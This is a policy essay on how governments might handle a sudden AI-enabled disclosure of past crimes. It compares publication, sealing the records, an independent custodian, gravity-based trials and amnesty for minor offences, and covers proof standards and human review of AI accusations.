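The selection problem is severe here. A strong successor party can block or delay measures that would weaken it, so some of these parties may have faced early measures because they were already weak. The result is also hard to apply to an AI disclosure that implicates every party. Acting early against one old ruling party may help its democratic rivals, but if all parties were targeted, voters would look for somebody new, as Italians did when they turned to Berlusconi.

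## Governance options for a sudden AI-enabled disclosure

A government facing a sudden disclosure has roughly five options. It can publish everything, close the records and restrict AI searches of the past, or give the results to an independent custodian who releases them in stages. It can sort cases by gravity, with trials for the worst offences, vetting for high office and a conditional amnesty for everyone else. Or it can forgive minor offences. Some of these combine well; for example, a custodian could sort the cases.

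The table rates each option by its likely effects on stability, legitimacy and victims, and by whether it would still work once copies of the information had spread. No country has tried any of these options after a disclosure by AI, so the ratings are judgements based on older cases.

| Option | Stability | Legitimacy | Harm to victims | Works once copies circulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Violence unlikely, but governments may fall | High at first, then lower as errors emerge | Severe | Yes |
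| Close the records | Calm at first, with a lasting risk of blackmail | Low if officials seem to be protecting themselves | Low unless the records leak | No |
| Independent custodian | Good | Depends on its independence | Low | Partly |
| Sort by gravity | Some risk from powerful people facing trial | Probably the highest | Moderate | Mostly |
| Forgive minor offences | Good | Depends on what counts as minor | Low for most, but some victims would feel betrayed | Yes |

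### Publishing everything

The science fiction writer David Brin made the best-known case for universal transparency in *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of a 1998 book. He imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post. Only the police can watch the pictures in the first city, while every resident of the second can watch them, along with pictures from inside the police control room. Brin thinks these are the only choices, because no law will keep surveillance tools from the rich and powerful, and a ban would only make everyone else believe that nobody was watching. He also argues that criticism is the only known remedy for error, and that leaders will avoid it if they can. In 2025 he still considered much of the book relevant, according to Cosmic Log's *How watching the watchers could help stop Big Brother*.

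Ang and Nalepa's model of blackmail somewhat supports this argument, since nobody can blackmail a politician with a secret that everyone knows. But Brin's cameras improve behaviour because people know that others can see them, and a disclosure can't change what people did when they thought nobody was looking. Homes also stay private in Brin's open city, whereas an AI search could cover messages that people sent from home.

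The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Privacy and Power*, objects that mutual openness fails when one side is already much stronger. He compares power to an exponent applied to new information. Three units of information are worth 3 to a citizen with a power of 1, but 9 to an official with a power of 2. A police officer who learns a driver's name can search databases and open a file, but the driver can do very little with the officer's name.

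Schneier wants openness for officials. In one of his examples, a teenager arrested in New York in 2005 secretly recorded his interrogation. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned the teenager. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered the teenager seven years instead of 15 and charged the detective with perjury. Brin's later position is similar. According to Foresight Institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, he wants transparency "aimed upward at the elites". That would justify publishing an AI's discoveries about ministers but not about their drivers.

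An online essay with the same title as Brin's book, *The Transparent Society*, defends openness about everyone, mainly because it would prevent terrible crimes. Its author concedes that many laws would become too harsh if the authorities enforced them every time. One reader predicted that the people at the top would find reasons to exempt themselves. The author replied that a country that stopped halfway should undo the whole attempt. A country could not undo the exposure of past wrongdoing, because nobody can make a published secret private again.

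The legal scholar Mark Fenster doubts that publishing documents achieves much by itself. According to Aftergood's summary in *Against Naive Transparency* (2017), he argues that documents show only part of how officials make decisions, that a release can mislead people by omission or overwhelm them with its size, and that much of the public isn't paying attention. (Columbia Journalism Review suggested that confusion might even have been the aim of the Epstein release.) Fenster also finds that large leaks usually do less damage than governments fear. Aftergood adds that some disclosures clearly work. More than 100 trials of suspected war criminals in Latin America have used evidence from US government documents, which courts could examine and act on.

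Without an institution in that role, the consequences can be arbitrary. The Epstein files ended careers in Norway, Sweden and Slovakia, and Fortune (2026) reported that almost everyone who lost a position had stayed friendly with Epstein after his conviction but faced no claims of sexual wrongdoing. British police arrested Peter Mandelson on suspicion of misconduct in public office, which he denies, according to Axios' *U.K. Prime Minister Keir Starmer resigns* (2026). Starmer had appointed him ambassador, which contributed to Starmer's resignation in June 2026, but Michigan Public's *Keir Starmer has resigned, paving way for a 7th U.K. prime minister* (2026) notes that many voters also thought he had failed to deliver change. In the United States, where most of the evidence came from, there had been no related arrests by April, according to OPB's *After the release of the Epstein files*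 (2026).

The record on stability is fairly reassuring, since the lists of alleged informers in Czechoslovakia, Poland and Latvia caused no known wave of violence, and Britain changed its prime minister through the usual process. The record on victims is much worse, since the Epstein release exposed nearly 100 of them. Legitimacy may suffer too, judging by the lower turnout among Mexicans who watched footage of corrupt politicians. But each of these cases involved a limited group of wrongdoers, and none is close in scale to a disclosure about everyone, which would reach nearly every family.

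### Closing the records

A government could instead close old records and forbid people to search them with AI. Many people might be grateful, judging by the East Germans who suspected the Stasi had a file on them but never asked to see it.

European law already contains part of such a ban. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations may process data about criminal offences only under official control or where a law specifically allows it. A company that searched old emails for crimes on its own initiative would probably break this rule. The regulation also lets people ask an organisation to delete data about them, under its right to erasure. In 2014 the EU's highest court, applying an earlier version of the law, required Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a Spanish man's debts from the search results for his name, but the newspaper could keep the notice online.

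The right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has large exceptions, including for journalism, legal claims and public archives. The regulation also exempts purely personal activities, so it would not stop someone at home from searching a leaked archive for their neighbours. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google did not have to remove links from its sites outside the EU. Someone who wants data erased also has to know who holds it, which is hopeless once thousands of people have copies. American law protects publishers even more. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that a radio host was not liable for broadcasting an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording.

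Courts could also exclude stolen evidence, but they often accept it. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the German secret service bought data on 800 people in 2006 from a former employee of a Liechtenstein bank, who had copied it illegally. Prosecutors used the data to get a warrant to search a couple's home. Germany's Constitutional Court allowed the use of such data, DW reported, and the European Court found that the search had not violated the couple's rights (TaxLive's *K.S. and M.S. v. Germany* summarises the judgment). A German court had acquitted the couple before the European Court ruled, as Weblaw notes. The same purchase led to the conviction of the head of Deutsche Post. Television cameras had filmed him leaving his villa with a prosecutor long before his trial.

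German courts exclude evidence mainly when the authorities have broken the rules seriously and deliberately. American courts exclude evidence from many illegal police searches, but generally not evidence that a private person stole and handed over. Rules of evidence would therefore do little to stop prosecutors from using a leak, and they don't bind employers or neighbours.

The research on blackmail is a strong reason not to rely on closed records. Secrecy leaves the information with whoever already has it, and may make it more valuable to them. Closing the records also looks like self-protection if the officials who order it are among those with the most to hide. The comparison with East Germany is weak because the Stasi's files were mostly on paper in buildings the new state controlled, whereas no government can lock up what a foreign agency has already recorded. A temporary ban might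 still be worthwhile because a few months' delay would give parliament time to pass better rules and offenders time to confess.

### An independent custodian

Germany's Stasi archive is the best evidence for giving the results to an independent body. It has received more than seven million requests and protected victims' names, and no wave of revenge is known to have followed. The release of the Epstein files is evidence against relying on a body that answers to the government. Lawmakers from both parties said the Justice Department had wrongly blacked out parts of the files, according to ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026). WHYY's *Justice Department withheld and removed some Epstein files related to Trump* describes gaps in the files about the president, who can dismiss the department's leaders.

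The German comparison is weakest on political power. Most people incriminated by the Stasi files had already lost power, but a custodian of AI results might have to investigate the ministers who set its budget.

Leaving the archive to private groups is also risky. Rangelov and Teitel, in *The Justice Archive*, compare archives of past abuses in Latin America and the Balkans. Groups that cooperate with the state may end up serving its version of history, while those that oppose it, as in Serbia, may produce a "shadow archive" with little influence. A custodian therefore needs legal powers that only the state can give, but no single government should be able to control it.

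*Justice-Ready Digital Public Infrastructure* (Banozic-Tang, 2025) recommends splitting cryptographic keys to divide control over sensitive public systems among independent parties. If *n* parties each hold one share of a key and any *k* of them can open the records together, a group with *m* shares can open the records alone when *m* ≥ *k* and can block everyone else when *m* > *n* − *k*. With six parties and *k* = 4, a government that controls two of them can neither open the records alone nor block the others. If it gains a third, it can block searches but still can't run one in secret.

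The parties could be a court, the government, the largest opposition party, an ombudsman, a university and a victims' organisation. They would have to approve the instructions for each type of search. The system should also log every search and let people see who has searched for their name. A reader of Schneier's essay suggested something similar for police databases.

### Proof and human review

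A custodian needs stronger proof for decisions that do more damage. One possible scale borrows its standards from the courts.

| Decision | Standard of proof |
|---|---|
| Request more records | Reasonable suspicion |
| Tell a victim who has asked to know | More likely true than not |
| Publish a finding about someone in high office | Clear and convincing evidence, after the person has replied |
| Imprison someone (courts only) | Beyond reasonable doubt |

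An AI result alone should justify no more than a request for records. Courts have not settled how to treat such results. A proposed American rule, Rule 707, would have made AI evidence offered without an expert witness pass the same test as expert testimony (quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*). A judge would have to find that the system had enough data, used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. In June 2026 the responsible committee sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect. A custodian could adopt the same test without waiting for the courts.

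People would also have to check each match. In the earlier example, a search flagged 90,000 guilty and 99,000 innocent adults. If reviewers confirm 95% of the guilty and mistakenly confirm 5% of the innocent, 85,500 guilty and 4,950 innocent people remain accused, so about 95% of the accusations are correct, up from 48%. The improvement would be smaller if reviewers saw only the same misleading records as the AI, so they need access to other sources.

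Reviewing all 189,000 people at five hours a case would take 945,000 hours, or about three years for a staff of 200 each working 1,600 hours a year. Starting with people in high office would be much quicker. If the search flags the holders of the 5,000 most powerful posts at the same rate as everyone else, there would be about 95 cases. Ten reviewers could spend 50 hours on each and finish in under four months.

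Reviewers should also check any automated redactions. The journalist Katie Phang (2026), who is suing over the Epstein files, says the government has admitted using AI software to redact and withhold documents.

### Notice, reply and the right not to know

In February 2026, Representative Ro Khanna read out in Congress six men's names that the Justice Department had blacked out in the Epstein files, and accused the department of shielding wealthy and powerful people. According to CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files*, the department later said several of the men were "completely random people" from an old FBI line-up. Four of the six appeared in only one document. The FBI had called another of the men a "co-conspirator" in a document, but his representative said a prosecutor had described him that same year as a source of information, not a target.

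A duty to give notice would have forced somebody to find out who the men were before publishing their names. A custodian should send accused people the original records, give them perhaps 30 days to reply, and publish the reply with any finding. Early publication can also endanger trials. Three brothers on trial for sex trafficking in New York asked for a mistrial because the Epstein files had falsely suggested a link to them. The judge refused after questioning the jurors individually, PBS News reported.

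Victims need a different kind of notice, because asking a woman whether she would like to know what happened to her son tells her that something happened. The custodian would have to ask all adults, before the first search, what they would want to be told. They could choose to learn everything, to learn nothing, or to have the custodian tell a relative or doctor first. People who didn't answer should probably hear nothing unless they were in danger, since they could ask later.

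Officials in power should get the same notice as everyone else, but no chance to delay publication. The custodian could publish confirmed findings about all parties on the same day, in an order fixed by law. An independent auditor should be able to check the cases the custodian dropped.

### Sorting cases by gravity

Sorting cases by the gravity of the crimes combines the measures best supported by evidence. Dancy and colleagues linked prosecutions to less repression after dictatorships, and dismissing a former informer raised trust in the government in all three countries David studied. The main warning comes from South Africa, where only 293 members of the old security forces applied for amnesty and most of those who kept silent never faced trial. Argentina's officers first rebelled after courts had summoned hundreds of them, so the number of trials matters too.

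The comparison is weakest for the people in the middle. Research on trials mostly covers killing and torture, and research on vetting covers countries where few officials were guilty. Neither shows how the public would react if a government put 1,800 people on trial and offered a bargain to 88,200 others.

Suppose a country adopts this system and gives offenders three months to confess before anyone searches the records. During that time, everyone can also register whether they would want to know about wrongs committed against them.

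A planning officer in a small town claimed €1,800 in 2009 for journeys she never made. If she confesses in time, she repays the money with interest, perhaps €3,000 in all, and keeps her job. The custodian doesn't publish her name, because she doesn't hold high office. If she says nothing, she has a 95% chance of being caught and having to pay a €10,000 penalty, an average loss of €9,500. She would still get the records and 30 days to reply, in case the claims belonged to a colleague with a similar name.

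The interior minister commanded a police station where officers beat a prisoner to death in 2003. He ordered a doctor to record the cause as heart failure. The search finds his message, and reviewers find the original medical notes and question the doctor, who confirms the order. The minister can't get an amnesty for a crime this serious. He gets the same 30 days to reply, but because he controls the police, he has to give up his duties while the panel considers the case. If the panel finds the evidence clear and convincing, it publishes the finding and bars him from office. A court then decides whether he is guilty. An early and full admission could earn him a shorter sentence, which would give him less reason to resist.

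The prisoner's mother believes that her son died of a heart attack. She has registered that she doesn't want to know about past wrongs, so the custodian doesn't contact her. But she may still find out, because her daughter has registered to be told and newspapers will cover the minister's trial. The mother can't have a veto, because other people need protection from the minister. The court could keep her son's name out of its public documents, and the custodian could tell the daughter privately, but the daughter would then have to decide whether to tell her mother. A right not to know therefore protects people least when the crime is grave and the accused is famous, which is when the news may hurt the most.

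### Forgiving minor offences

Many countries already forgive old convictions. Under Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, most convictions become "spent" after a period without further crime. In England and Wales, a fine now becomes spent after a year, and a prison sentence of one to four years becomes spent four years after it ends. For most jobs, people don't have to mention a spent conviction, and an employer can't lawfully dismiss them for it. Someone who maliciously publishes a spent conviction can lose a libel case even though what they published is true.

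After an AI disclosure, these laws would protect a man convicted of a small fraud in 2005 but not a man who committed the same fraud and was never caught. Parliament could close this gap by treating an old minor offence as spent if a conviction at the time would be spent by now. This would forgive only offences that society already forgives in people who were caught. Some voters would object that the convicted man at least paid his fine, so parliament could require the other man to pay one too.

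Forgiveness of this kind should probably be automatic. The legal scholars J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr studied people in Michigan who could ask a court to set aside a conviction, and found that only 6.5% had succeeded within five years. The wages of those who succeeded rose by more than 20% within about a year, though they may have applied because they were already looking for better work.

The evidence from West Germany also favours leniency, since people generally supported democracy more where panels had punished many minor Nazis lightly. But those panels convicted the people they fined, so we can learn little from the comparison about forgiving people without any procedure. Experience elsewhere is less encouraging. In northern Uganda, many people continued to reject former rebels who had received amnesty, and the American offer to tax evaders seems to have encouraged more evasion.

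Deciding what counts as minor would be hard. Stealing €500 from a supermarket and stealing it from a pensioner's purse might fall into the same legal category. A sensible rule might exclude offences against a particular person unless that person had received compensation.

### What governments can prepare beforehand

Politicians can agree on fair rules more easily before they know whom the rules will hurt. Parliament should therefore act in advance to define grave and minor offences, set the order of the cases and appoint the custodian.

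*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI in general. Research by AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions would still need time to think. Robert Kennedy believed that the United States would have taken a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if forced to decide within 24 hours. Some agreements, such as those to share power, are feasible only if made in advance. The paper does not discuss the exposure of past crimes, but its point about timing applies to it too.

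Banozic-Tang makes the most detailed recent proposal for public records. Governments now run digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange, and she wants these to produce evidence that people could still trust after a change of regime. Records should show where they came from and who has handled them, so that courts can accept them. The software should also make tampering visible, which it can do by calculating a short digital fingerprint for each record and combining the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains. Changing any record changes the final fingerprint, so if a custodian publishes it before the first search, an auditor can later detect whether anyone has altered or removed a record.

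The technique can't show that a record was true or complete when it entered the system. It also doesn't help with existing records that lack this protection, which include most evidence of past wrongdoing. Any digital signatures should use newer post-quantum methods, given the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. Banozic-Tang expects resistance from leaders who fear that the records could incriminate them. For the same reason, her timetable of first standards by 2026 and worldwide adoption by 2030 seems optimistic.

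Researchers have paid more attention to using AI within transitional justice than to coping with a sudden disclosure. Impunity Watch's *Artificial Intelligence and Transitional Justice* maps more than 40 projects on four continents, many of which use AI to organise evidence of abuses. The organisation says there is still very little research on how to do this well.

Governments could start by running an AI search on old cases in which courts had already established who was guilty, and counting its mistakes. Hidden crimes may be harder to recognise than solved ones, so the real error rate would probably be higher. But even a rough figure would help officials decide how many reviewers to train, and give innocent people something to cite when an AI accused them.

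### If the information is already public

Several safeguards fail as soon as anyone can download the results. The state can no longer close the records, control who searches them, reward people for confessing before it has the evidence, or warn people before their names appear. Victims who don't want to know have to rely on everyone around them not to tell them.

The state can still control its own response and some of the public's. It can try the gravest cases, remove people from powerful posts and treat minor offences as spent. It can also forbid employers, landlords and insurers from acting on certain information, as the Stasi Records Act did. Such bans are hard to enforce, because an employer can give another reason for a dismissal, but they help in clear cases and let decent employers know what other employers will be expected to do.

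A custodian would still be useful, mainly for correcting the record. Poland's archive told people only whether they were the person in the leaked index. A custodian should also examine the original evidence and issue a public certificate to anyone the AI had wrongly accused, starting with people who had lost a job or received threats. The law could require websites and AI companies to show the certificate beside the accusation. In the earlier example, 99,000 innocent people might want one, so the custodian should hire and train its reviewers before they are needed.
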